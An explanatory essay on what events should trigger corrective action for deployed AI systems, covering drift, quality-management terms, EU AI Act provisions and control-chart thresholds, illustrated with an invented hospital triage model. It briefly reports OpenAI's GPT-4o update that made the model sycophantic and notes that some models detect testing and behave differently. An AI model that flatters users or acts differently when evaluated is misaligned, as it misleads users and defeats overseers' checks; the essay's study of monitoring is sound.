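# What should trigger corrective action on a deployed AI system

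## Corrective action and the events that can start it

Corrective action is any step someone takes because a deployed AI system has failed or may fail. Examples include retraining a model on newer data, going back to an earlier version, switching off a feature and withdrawing the product. A trigger is an event or measurement that obliges someone to begin corrective action. With ordinary software the trigger is often hard to miss, because the program crashes or returns an error. But an AI system can keep answering promptly and in the right format while its answers get worse. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, calls these silent failures. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which events or measurements will be triggers. This may be the provider, which develops or sells the system,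 or the deployer, such as a hospital, bank or police force, which uses it in its own work.

### Why a system that passed its tests can still need fixing

Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, explains why even rigorous tests fall short. A generative model can answer the same input differently each time, and no test reproduces the variety of what real users do. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in use.

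A model learns the relation between inputs and correct answers from past data, and later cases may not resemble that data. Engineers call this drift. For hospitals, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists changes in patients, clinical practice, the coding of diagnoses, equipment and disease prevalence among the causes. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* points out that a software update in an upstream system can be enough, even if nobody changes the model. If a laboratory's new software reports a blood value in different units, for example, the model receives numbers on a different scale from those it was trained on. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats decline in performance as a risk rather than a certainty, which is a reason to monitor for it instead of retraining on a fixed timetable.

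Users change too. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how to document "interpretive drift", their name for the way people change their behaviour because they use the system. A doctor who comes to trust a tool may check it less, so the same error rate causes more harm. New kinds of users also arrive. For example, children may end up using a chatbot that office workers tested.

A supplier's update can introduce a fault into a deployed system even when the deployer has changed nothing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, as had A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation used in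 the launch decision measured sycophancy. OpenAI later concluded that its changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Attackers keep looking for weaknesses after testing ends. A deployed system includes servers, tools and filters as well as a model, and Rao and colleagues observe that these parts, together with users' interactions, give an attacker many places to try. A system can become unsafe when someone discovers a new method of attack, even if none of its components has changed.

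Finally, some failures are too rare to show up reliably in a test of ordinary size. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one in 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no such answer. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time of the faulty update. If each person had one conversation a week, the same failure rate would produce 5,000 dangerous answers a week.

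### Correction, corrective action and preventive action

Quality management, which manufacturers use to keep products up to specification, has a stricter vocabulary for responding to faults. The ISO 9000 standard defines the terms, and ISO 13485 sets the corresponding requirements for medical device makers. A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. A correction removes the nonconformity but not its cause. Corrective action, in the 2015 wording that ANSI's *Corrective Action vs. Preventive Action* reproduces, is "action to eliminate the cause of a nonconformity and to prevent recurrence". Preventive action removes the cause of a nonconformity that has not happened yet.

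The US Food and Drug Administration's training talk *Corrective and Preventive Actions* illustrates the terms with a misspelled word on a slide. Fixing the word is a correction. Finding out why misspellings reach the slides and adding a spell-check when preparing them is corrective action. A colleague who hears about the problem and adopts a spell-check before making any slides has taken preventive action.

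OpenAI's response to the GPT‑4o episode can be classified the same way. Rolling back the update was a correction, because it withdrew the flattering model but left in place the process that had produced it. OpenAI then announced changes to its training techniques and to the model's standing instructions to steer it away from sycophancy. These changes were corrective action because they were aimed at the cause. The company also promised evaluations for problems other than sycophancy, which are preventive. A competitor's decision to start testing for sycophancy after reading the news would also be preventive. The Global Harmonization Task Force's *Guidance on corrective action and preventive action and related QMS processes* (2010), written by medical-device regulators and industry, classes a measure as preventive when an organisation that has not yet had the failure adopts it. The Task Force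 avoided the common abbreviation CAPA, for "corrective and preventive action", because people had wrongly inferred from it that every corrective action needs a preventive one.

People who work on AI usually use the term more loosely. Naveed and colleagues, for example, list rollback, retraining, repairs to data and restrictions on functionality as corrective actions, though by the ISO definition a rollback alone would often be only a correction. The looser usage does no harm as long as nobody assumes that a rollback completes the response. In the US, the strict definitions also have legal force for medical device makers, because FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), in effect since 2 February 2026, incorporates ISO 13485:2016 and the definitions in ISO 9000:2015. ISO's *Quality management* (2026) replaced the 2015 standard in May and modified some definitions, but the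 US rule cites the 2015 edition.

Removing the cause of a fault is harder in machine learning than in conventional software. A contribution to *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the proceedings of a symposium on the Upper Rhine, gives the example of an intensive care monitoring system that makes systematic errors. In conventional software, the manufacturer would find the bug and fix it. In a machine learning system, the fault may lie deep in the data or the model, with no clear reason for it and no established way to find one, and a manual fix can easily cause side effects elsewhere. It is therefore tempting to make only a correction, which deals with the immediate problem without removing its cause, because that is often all an engineer knows how to do quickly.

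### From signal to closure

In an invented example, a hospital uses a model to read the records of incoming patients and flag those who need urgent review by a doctor. Each week 500 cases get a confirmed outcome, meaning that a clinician establishes afterward whether the patient needed urgent review. The hospital compares later measurements against a baseline error rate of 8%, or 40 errors in an ordinary week, counting both missed patients and needless flags. Of the 500 cases, 50 come from one minority group.

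Under the Task Force's process, an organisation lists its sources of information, sets criteria for each, and names the people who must act, all before anything has gone wrong. The criteria include those for escalation, which manufacturers call action levels, trigger points or thresholds. The Task Force wanted these to be numerical wherever possible, so that two people looking at the same data would reach the same decision. It acknowledged that the first criteria for a new technology may be hard to set, and said that manufacturers should plan to revise them as evidence comes in.

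Suppose the hospital's errors rise from 40 a week to 60, a rate of 12%, and stay there. Joe Tartal, the FDA official who gives the training talk, describes a similar case in manufacturing, where a process with a known reject rate of 5% begins to reject 10%. He would open an investigation because something has changed since the process was validated, regardless of whether a 10% reject rate might be tolerable in itself.

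The hospital can act before it understands the cause. For example, it might have a doctor read every record that the model leaves unflagged. This limits the harm and counts as a correction. Investigators then check whether complaints or incident reports show the same problem, separate symptoms from causes, and agree on where to stop, because an exhaustive inquiry delays the repair. Under the Task Force's rule of thumb, investigators have probably found the significant causes if removing those found so far would correct 80% of the effects.

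If the cause is the laboratory's change of units, retraining the model on the new numbers might bring the error rate down, but the hospital would still be exposed to the next change of units. Converting the values and adding an automatic unit check to the input would address the cause. *High Time for Pathology AI* therefore treats retraining as one option after a root-cause investigation, not as the standard response to every shift. A team that retrains its model after every alert gives others reason to doubt that it has investigated the cause. Tartal had the same doubt about companies he audited that repeatedly recorded staff "training" as the corrective action.

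Before the repair goes live, someone verifies that it removes the cause, covers every affected product and creates no new risk. Tartal's spell-check, for example, might start changing correct words. Afterwards the organisation gathers data for a set period, three or six months in the Task Force's examples, and compares the results with a goal it set beforehand. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a statistical version for AI, which models failures over time and compares them before and after the action, accounting for changes in model version and tools. If the action has not worked, the organisation reopens the investigation. If the action has caused a new problem, the organisation puts that problem through the same process as a new signal. The case closes only when the check succeeds. Tartal describes companies in several industries that never reached this check because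 they investigated a fault and chose the remedy but failed to carry it out.

Few faults need all of this. Where the risk is low and the fault is unlikely to recur, the Task Force allowed an organisation to make only a correction, or to do nothing, provided that it keeps counting faults so that it notices any that recur.

It is unclear how well this process works for AI. Naveed and colleagues found that software now does much of the observing and alerting, while people still do most of the investigating and responding. Of the 78 sources in their review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report only offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of clinical AI, found that monitoring was easier to act on where hospitals had tied it to a corrective pathway with an owner and a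 route for escalation. This supports the general design of the process but does not establish which triggers are the right ones.

### Five kinds of signal

Five kinds of signal can start corrective action, and each is suited to catching a different fault early. Measured performance, the comparison of outputs with confirmed outcomes, can show a general decline too slight for any one person to notice. When the hospital's error rate rises from 8% to 12%, a doctor who handles ten of the model's cases a week sees one extra error every two or three weeks. Differences between groups show a fault that the average hides. If the error rate for the 50 minority patients each week doubles from 8% to 16%, the four extra errors raise the overall rate only from 8% to 8.8%. Security findings can expose a weakness before anyone has used it to do harm. Safety incidents, in which the system's own output or conduct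 causes harm, reveal rare and severe failures, including kinds nobody had thought to measure. Complaints can reveal errors in cases that never get a confirmed outcome, because the person affected knows the output was wrong.

Some of these signals matter only when they accumulate. One wrong flag at the hospital means very little, since the model produces about 40 wrong outputs in a good week, and investigating each would leave no time for other work. Performance and group differences therefore need a threshold, the value at which a measurement becomes a trigger. Participants in the NIST workshops asked for "deviation thresholds" of this kind, and there are statistical formulas for choosing them. Thresholds also become outdated. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating them at regular intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after a model update or a marked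 shift in the data.

Other events are enough on their own to start corrective action. The Task Force's example is an incident alleging a death or serious injury, which goes to the improvement phase for immediate action. The organisation acts on the allegation, before an investigation has established whether its product was responsible. Waiting for such events to reach a threshold would mean waiting for more deaths or serious injuries. Laws require some of these events to be reported. Finding a vulnerability that would give an attacker control of the system is also enough, even if no attack has yet taken place.

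Whether a signal calls for immediate action or is only counted depends on the severity of the actual or possible harm as well as the kind of signal. Most complaints are worth counting, but one from a patient's family that describes a fatal delay calls for immediate action. A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, may also call for immediate action if the possible harm was grave. Otherwise, it is added to a count.

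### Who holds which signal

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists, among the conditions that degrade human oversight, relevant cues that are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. Suppose the provider of the hospital's model installs a new version on Monday. By the following week, the hospital's records contain more errors than usual, and a patient whom the model failed to flag has gone home and come back by ambulance. The provider knows about the new version, the hospital has the outcomes, and the patient knows about the harm.

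Providers know a model's versions and training data and can compare its behaviour across many customers, but they often don't know how customers use it unless a deployer tells them. Rao and colleagues found several obstacles to sharing this information. Activity logs may contain personal data that is illegal to share without consent, privacy commitments to business customers may block disclosure, and companies have little incentive to report incidents. In policing, the gap is partly deliberate. Under the European Commission's *Recital 155*, part of the explanatory preamble to the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems should monitor them after sale so that they can take corrective action in time, but this monitoring excludes the sensitive operational data of law-enforcement deployers.

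Deployers see outcomes late and incompletely. The correct answer for a case, which engineers call its label, may arrive weeks after the output, require a specialist to establish, or never arrive. The hospital's 500 weekly cases are only those with a confirmed outcome. If patients whom the model wrongly left unflagged tend to go home and seek care elsewhere, the 8% understates the model's errors, and an increase in such errors would not show in the weekly count.

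The people affected by an AI system may be the first to know of a harm, but they have the weakest means of reporting it. They may not know that a model was involved or that they can complain, and Rao and colleagues add that a burdensome form discourages even those who do know. Professional reporting also has gaps. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, which discusses AI that clears normal X-rays without a radiologist, says adverse event reports are likely to be insufficient for monitoring because reporting rates for medical devices are typically low. It suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the images that the AI has called normal. The hospital could likewise review a random selection of unflagged patients to learn the outcomes of people who would otherwise be missing from its figures.

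## Events that laws and official guidance treat as triggers

Laws and official guidance mostly describe triggers in words and leave numerical thresholds to the organisations that must comply. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024 but applying in stages, is a detailed example, with separate triggers for providers, deployers and the public authorities that supervise the market. Its strictest duties concern systems it classes as high-risk, which fall into two groups. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement. The second covers AI that serves as a safety component in a product, or is itself a product, when one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I requires outside certification of that product. Many medical devices fall into this second group.

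### What obliges a provider to act

*Article 20* of the EU AI Act requires a provider to take corrective action immediately when it considers, or has "reason to consider", that a high-risk system it has supplied does not conform to the Act. The provider can bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform distributors and any deployers and importers.

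The phrase "reason to consider" widens the trigger a good deal. A provider clearly meets the test if it reads its complaints and concludes that something is wrong. On a natural reading, a provider that never read them also meets it if they would have worried a competent company. In a plain-language summary without legal force, the Commission describes the duty as falling on providers that "suspect or confirm" non-compliance. That is slightly narrower than the article, since a company can have reason to suspect a fault without suspecting it.

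Article 20 is triggered by non-conformity, and it sets no error rate, number of complaints or minimum number of people harmed. For measured performance, the relevant requirement is in Article 15. A high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level in the instructions for use. Any numerical threshold therefore comes from the provider. If the invented hospital's model is high-risk and its provider declared an error rate of 8%, a lasting rise to 12% is a strong reason to consider the system non-compliant. If the provider had instead declared "no more than 15%", the model would still be within its declaration, and anyone invoking Article 20 would have to argue that 15% was never appropriate or that the model fails some other requirement.

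A provider whose system fails a requirement must restore conformity, and a rollback might achieve that. If the provider becomes aware that the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it has a separate duty to investigate the causes immediately, together with the deployer if a deployer reported the problem. It must also inform the authorities and any outside body that certified the system. In quality management terms, restoring conformity may require only a correction, while the investigation begins the search for a cause, which corrective action depends on.

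A provider needs evidence before it can have reason to consider its system faulty. *Article 72*, in the Commission's edition, therefore requires providers to actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data from deployers or other sources throughout a system's lifetime, so that they can judge whether it still complies. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. Under the Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, this monitoring is meant to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Article 72 does not itself set a trigger for such action. It requires providers to base their monitoring on a written plan, but does not require the plan to contain a threshold.

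The original Act would have made plans more uniform by requiring the Commission to adopt a binding template, with a list of the elements to include, by 2 February 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed that requirement in July. The Commission must now publish guidance, including an optional template for providers, by 2 September 2027.

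Some of the evidence is held by companies further up the supply chain. A company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The Omnibus specifies what the original supplier must then give the new provider, including information about known limitations and failure modes and targeted access for testing. The original supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The new provider may then have to find weaknesses that the supplier already knew about.

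### What obliges a deployer to stop

*Article 26*, in the Commission's edition, requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system on the basis of the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, which the Act defines separately, they must inform the provider immediately.

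This trigger is easier to apply than the provider's in one respect, because a hospital only has to decide whether a model may be dangerous, not whether it conforms to a long regulation. But the Act takes its definition of "risk" from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. Under that definition, a product presents a risk if its potential for harm goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose and normal or foreseeable use. Every model that sorts patients will miss some of them, and the hospital presumably accepted an 8% error rate when it bought the system. It therefore has to decide whether 12% is still acceptable, and the law gives no figure for this.

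The required response, by contrast, is drastic, because the article offers no milder step than suspension. A hospital that wanted to keep the model running while a doctor reread every unflagged record would have to argue that the extra reading removes the risk. A hospital short of doctors also has a motive to avoid concluding that it has "reason to consider" that the model may present a risk. Because the trigger is vague and the response is drastic, suspensions are likely to come late, although nobody can check this against experience until the duty applies.

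Under Article 26(5), a financial institution meets its monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial services law, so a bank will look there for its routine thresholds. The article also exempts police forces from passing on sensitive operational data.

The suspension duty also covers only risks that arise when the deployer follows the instructions. If the provider approved the hospital's model for adults and the hospital tries it on children, the duty does not apply. The hospital must still stop that use, because another paragraph of the same article requires deployers to follow the instructions. But the provider may never learn of the problem this way, even if every other hospital is making the same mistake.

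### What lets an authority order a repair

A market surveillance authority is the national body that checks products already on sale. *Article 79* of the EU AI Act, in the Commission's edition, requires it to evaluate an AI system when it has "sufficient reason" to consider that the system presents a risk, paying particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups. If it finds that the system does not comply with the Act, it must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which cannot exceed 15 working days, or less if the relevant product law sets a shorter period. The operator must then correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU.

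The limit of 15 working days applies to how long a repair may take, and doesn't define how bad a system must be before a repair is required. The period starts only after a harm has reached the authority, the authority has found sufficient reason to evaluate the system, and the evaluation has found non-compliance. Article 79 sets no limit in days on any of these stages. For a fault in training data, 15 working days may also be too short to find the cause, remove it and verify the result, which would leave a practical choice between a temporary correction and withdrawal.

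If the operator does not act adequately in time, the authority must restrict, withdraw or recall the system in its own country and notify the Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice the Act bans. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified.

Under *Article 82*, in the Commission's edition, an authority that finds a high-risk system compliant but still dangerous must require the operator to remove the risk, within a period that the authority may set. The provider that declared an error rate of up to 15% could therefore meet every requirement and still receive an order if its model puts patients in unacceptable danger at an error rate of 12%. Declaring such a high rate would only make Article 20 harder to invoke.

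The AI Office, a part of the Commission, will supervise many chatbots. Subject to exceptions, the Omnibus makes it mainly responsible for systems built on a general-purpose model that the same company or corporate group developed. The AI Office also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. When it finds an operator non-compliant, it can order measures "within a reasonable period" after sending the operator its preliminary findings. The operator can offer commitments instead, which the AI Office can make binding. The rule has no equivalent to the 15 working days, but the AI Office can impose penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day that an operator fails to carry out the corrective action ordered. A national authority that wants the AI Office to step in may wait up to four months to learn whether it will.

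### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, Articles 20 and 26 do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council postponed the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act, which include both articles, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as hiring tools (a 16-month delay), and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices (a 12-month delay). A new duty began on 2 December 2026 for providers whose systems could foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. These providers need safeguards that include correcting reported misuse.

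The Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Articles 72 and 73 on monitoring and reporting serious incidents. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, notes that the general application date stayed at 2 August 2026 except where a provision has its own date. The law firm Steptoe likewise takes the view, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, that duties the amendments do not specifically address keep their dates. Digital Policy Alert goes further in *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, interpreting the change as bringing monitoring and incident reporting for AI in regulated products forward to August 2026. Before the Omnibus, the Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* dated the Article 73 rules from August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives that date. The same site's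 *Article 26* gives the later dates for deployers' duties.

If these readings are right, the duty to monitor for faults under Article 72 began at least 16 months before the duty to correct them under Article 20. The gap is odd but has some logic, since a provider that starts monitoring early will have a baseline by the time it needs one. It is less clear whether the monitoring duty applies to any system yet. It covers "high-risk" systems, but the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III. It also requires data for judging compliance with Section 2 of that chapter, which does not apply yet either. The dates suggest that Article 72 is in force, but a provider could reasonably argue from the wording that it has little practical effect before December 2027. A cautious provider would start monitoring anyway, because it will need the data.

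If a high-risk system is on the market before Chapter III starts to apply, the amended Article 111 subjects its operators to the Act only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. The Parliament and Council explain that this exemption covers the system's type and model, so a provider can keep selling new units of an old design. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

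This exemption gives some providers a reason to prefer a superficial repair. Suppose a company puts a hiring tool on sale in 2026 and discovers in 2028 that it ranks some applicants wrongly. If the company patches the output without changing the design, the tool stays outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, including Article 20. If it redesigns the tool to remove the cause, the change may count as significant, and the company would then have to comply with all of those rules, including the requirement for a conformity assessment. Other law, such as discrimination law, applies in both cases.

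### Medical devices and management standards

Under the FDA's Quality Management System Regulation, which covers medical device makers in the US, the trigger for corrective action is a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement. That requirement can come from the manufacturer's own specification. A device that misses its specified accuracy is nonconforming however high or low the target was, so here too the manufacturer sets the threshold. Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, also uses nonconformity as the trigger. The organisation must react to it, deal with the consequences and evaluate whether it needs to eliminate the cause. Because the standard is voluntary and can apply to organisations of any kind, it could hardly set one error rate for all of them.

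For AI, this approach leaves open what a manufacturer should specify about performance after release, when drift may occur. The question was still unsettled when the FDA published its *Request For Public Comment* in September 2025. The agency observed that many AI devices are evaluated mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which do not predict how a device will behave as conditions change. Under the heading "Monitoring Triggers and Response Protocols", it asked manufacturers, hospitals and the public what triggers the need for more intensive evaluation, and how they define and respond to a decline in performance.

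The FDA was most interested in methods already used at scale in clinical settings and supported by evidence from practice. It also asked how organisations divide work between human reviewers and automated monitoring, and what obstacles they had met. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA stated that the document was for discussion and did not propose policy. The request suggests that the agency had no established threshold for declining AI performance, since it would otherwise have had less reason to ask others for theirs. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes a longer shift at the agency, from an early idea of a special approval route for adaptive algorithms towards detailed recommendations covering a device's whole life, including continuous monitoring.

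In Europe, a maker of AI medical devices will be subject to both the device rules and the AI Act, and the Omnibus is meant to limit the overlap. Manufacturers may include the monitoring that Article 72 requires in the plan they already keep under device law, if the protection is equivalent. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must also specify where existing product laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act does, so that parts of the Act need not apply in full. It can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 in this way. Those include the duty to take corrective action in Article 20, so for some devices the trigger that applies may be the one in the product law.

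The European Parliament and Council moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime and told the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions they listed for it to reflect include quality management, monitoring and incident reporting, but not Article 20, which covers corrective action. Manufacturers of AI-controlled machines will have to check the machinery rules to find out which events oblige them to correct a fault.

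### Triggers that come before any failure

All the triggers so far depend on something having gone wrong, or on a reason to think so. Guidance for police forces, courts and prisons adds events that should start a review even when the system seems to be working. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H*, part of an assessment template that this US think tank issued in March 2026, recommends a new, full assessment immediately if any of five events occurs:

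- an update changes the system's core functionality, learning processes or decision logic;
- someone applies the system to new uses or new populations;
- evidence appears of unexpected behaviour, systematic errors or declining performance;
- someone identifies bias, unequal effects on different groups or a constitutional problem;
- relevant laws, policies or human rights conditions change.

The template also requires a yearly reassessment of systems it classes as substantial-risk. If an assessment moves a system into a higher risk class, the stricter requirements apply at once. If the assessment places a system in the prohibited class, the agency must stop using that system immediately.

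The first two events are easy to recognise without statistics. If a police force bought number-plate software to find stolen cars and now wants to use it to search for missing people, it knows that it is changing the use. It can order the assessment before anyone relies on a wrong match. An update is equally easy to recognise, at least for the vendor. But a new evaluation helps only if it tests for the right problems. OpenAI evaluated its sycophantic GPT‑4o update before release, but not for sycophancy.

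The third event is harder to use as a trigger because generative systems behave unexpectedly all the time. An agency that took the wording literally would have to assess constantly, while a loose reading would let it put off the assessment indefinitely. The Council gives no numerical threshold, but it advises agencies to discuss with vendors how the triggers and access to data will work, and to negotiate monitoring duties into contracts where appropriate. The contract is a sensible place to set a threshold, since the agency and vendor can agree on a number that suits the tool and its volume of cases before a failure leads to a dispute.

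Other public guidance is more general still. The Australian government's *Monitor*, three statements on running AI systems after deployment, calls for continuous performance evaluation, anomaly detection and prompt remedies when outputs depart from the system's intended purpose. An agency that follows it will watch for the right kinds of problem but must decide for itself how large a departure matters.

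### Who should choose the number

The best argument for leaving the number to providers is that no single figure suits different systems, or even different users of one system. A law might, for example, require an investigation whenever a model's weekly error rate reached 12%. In the invented hospital, with 500 confirmed cases a week and an unchanged underlying rate of 8%, chance alone would produce such a week less than once in ten years. A small clinic using the same model might confirm only 25 cases a week, so three errors would take it to 12%. At the same underlying rate, it would see three or more errors in about one week in three, and would have to investigate each time even though the model had not got worse.

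The Parliament and Council made a related argument for dropping the binding monitoring template, saying that providers could then fit monitoring to their own organisation. The European Commission's case for the Omnibus also presented the change as giving businesses more flexibility, within a package that it expected to reduce compliance costs. A numerical limit in law could also give providers an excuse not to act. A provider whose model stood at 11.9% could say that it had not reached the limit, whatever its complaints showed. "Reason to consider" is vague, but it covers evidence that legislators did not anticipate.

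However, the provider both chooses the number and pays for the repair, so it has an interest in a generous declaration and a high threshold. Customers can discipline it only if they can compare its figures with those of its competitors. Vague criteria can also lead to disputes once a fault appears. The hospital may regard 12% as dangerous while the provider calls it normal variation, and neither has a rule to point to until an authority intervenes. The Global Harmonization Task Force preferred numerical criteria to prevent such disagreements. The Act's only repair deadline, 15 days, starts after an official finding, so time spent arguing before the finding does not count toward it.

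The clinic example is a good reason not to impose one threshold on every provider, but it doesn't justify letting a provider have no threshold, keep it secret, or choose it after a failure. A law could require each provider to write down its own threshold before release, justify it for the expected volume of cases, and give it to deployers and the authority. That would keep most of the flexibility and prevent much of the dispute after a failure, although the authority would still have to notice when a threshold was too lax. The Commission could take a step toward this by including thresholds in the template due in September 2027, but the template will be voluntary, so the providers with the most to gain from vagueness could decline to use it.

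| Rule | Triggering event | Who must act | Deadline | Does it give a number for the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider considers, or has reason to consider, that a high-risk system does not conform | Provider | Immediately | No |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) (same dates) | Reason to consider that use as instructed may present a risk | Deployer | Without undue delay | No |
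| AI Act, Article 72 (August 2026 on the readings above) | None of its own; monitoring is continuous | Provider | Throughout the system's lifetime | No |
| AI Act, Article 79 | Authority finds that a system under evaluation for risk does not comply | Operator that receives the order | Set by the authority; at most 15 working days, or less if product law is stricter | No |
| AI Act, Article 82 | Authority finds that a compliant high-risk system still presents a risk | Provider or other operator | Set by the authority | No |
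| AI Act, Article 75c | AI Office finds an operator non-compliant | Operator | A reasonable period set by the AI Office | No |
| US Quality Management System Regulation, with ISO 13485 | Nonconformity | Device manufacturer | No fixed number of days | No; the manufacturer's specification may |
| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 10.2 (voluntary) | Nonconformity | Organisation that adopts the standard | No fixed number of days | No |
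| Council on Criminal Justice template (voluntary) | Any of five events, including updates and new uses | Vendor, with the agency | Immediately; yearly in any case for substantial-risk systems | No |

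## How a threshold for declining performance is set

The law mostly leaves providers and deployers to set the threshold. They choose what to measure, set a baseline, decide how much worse than the baseline the model may become, and pick a rule for telling a real decline from random variation. Any such rule trades false alarms, which occur when nothing relevant has changed, against detection delay, the time between a real change and the alarm. Most of the statistical methods come from manufacturing. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct degradation, reports that people working in healthcare and machine learning now use them widely too.

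### Choosing the measure and the baseline

The invented hospital's error rate of 8% combines two very different kinds of mistake. Suppose the 40 errors in an ordinary week are 10 patients the model wrongly left unflagged and 30 needless flags. If the model later misses 20 patients and raises 20 needless flags, the error rate is still 8%, so a threshold on that rate would not detect the change. The hospital could set a separate threshold for missed patients, or it could weight the mistakes. If it counts each missed patient as ten needless flags, the weekly total rises from 130 to 220, which makes the decline obvious.

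If a model gives probabilities, its calibration can also worsen without a change in its error rate. When a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk, for example, turn out to need urgent review. Calibration matters when doctors act on the probability itself. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) presents a control chart for tracking it.

The baseline can be a figure fixed in advance or one measured on site. *P Chart*, a guide to charts for proportions, offers both options. The accuracy that the AI Act will require providers to declare could serve as the fixed figure. A local measurement fits the hospital's own patients better, but it has a margin of error. After one week of 500 cases, the standard error (roughly, the typical gap between a measured rate and the true one) is 1.2 percentage points, so a measured 8% is compatible with a true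 rate between about 5.6% and 10.4%. Ten weeks of data reduce the standard error to 0.4 points. Those weeks should be typical of the year, because a baseline measured in summer could make every flu season look like a decline.

### What loss is worth a repair

A small decline may not justify action. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) therefore tests whether a model's risk, such as its error rate, exceeds the baseline by more than a tolerance chosen beforehand. The tolerance can be absolute, such as two percentage points, or relative, such as a quarter of the baseline. For the hospital, these two tolerances are equal. The method also works with a fixed minimum, such as 80% accuracy.

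One way to choose the tolerance is to compare the harm from the extra errors with the burden of a repair. If the hospital's error rate rises from 8% to 10%, it makes 10 extra errors a week. Suppose the hospital judges that a repair would be as great a burden as 100 errors, counting staff time, testing and the risk of introducing a new fault. A repair that removes all the extra errors would then take 10 weeks to make up for that burden.

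More generally, let n be the number of cases a week, d the rise in the error rate, T the number of weeks for which the hospital expects to keep using the model, and C the cost of the repair measured in errors. The repair is worthwhile if n × d × T is greater than C, so the tolerance is

d = C / (n × T)

If the hospital will use the model for another 26 weeks, the tolerance is 100 / (500 × 26), or about 0.8 percentage points. If it will replace the model in five weeks, only a rise of more than four points justifies the repair, although a smaller step such as rereading some records may still be worthwhile. If the repair would remove only half the excess, the tolerance doubles.

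A repair that costs less can be justified by a smaller number of errors. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026), a study of credit models, assigns a cost of 5 to retraining and 1 to recalibration, which adjusts the model's probabilities without changing how it ranks cases. If a hospital used that ratio and considered retraining as costly as 100 errors, it would consider recalibration as costly as 20. Recalibration that prevented 10 excess errors a week would then make up for its cost in two weeks. But recalibration can't help if the model has started ranking the wrong patients as urgent. The study also assumed its cost ratio rather than measuring it, so a hospital would have to use its own figures.

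The weakest part of the calculation is the judgment of how much money or staff time it is worth spending to avoid an error, because reasonable people will disagree about the value of not missing a patient. The calculation also applies only to errors that the hospital is prepared to count, not to events such as a death, which call for immediate action.

### A control chart for the hospital

The tolerance of 0.8 points is smaller than the ordinary variation from one week to the next, so the hospital can't simply investigate whenever the weekly rate exceeds 8.8%. A control chart plots each week's rate against a limit that allows for chance. *P Chart* gives the usual upper limit for a proportion, where p is the baseline and n the number of cases:

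upper limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

When p is 0.08 and n is 500, the square root is 1.21 percentage points. This is the standard error, which engineers call sigma. The three-sigma limit is therefore 11.6%, and a more sensitive two-sigma limit would be 10.4%.

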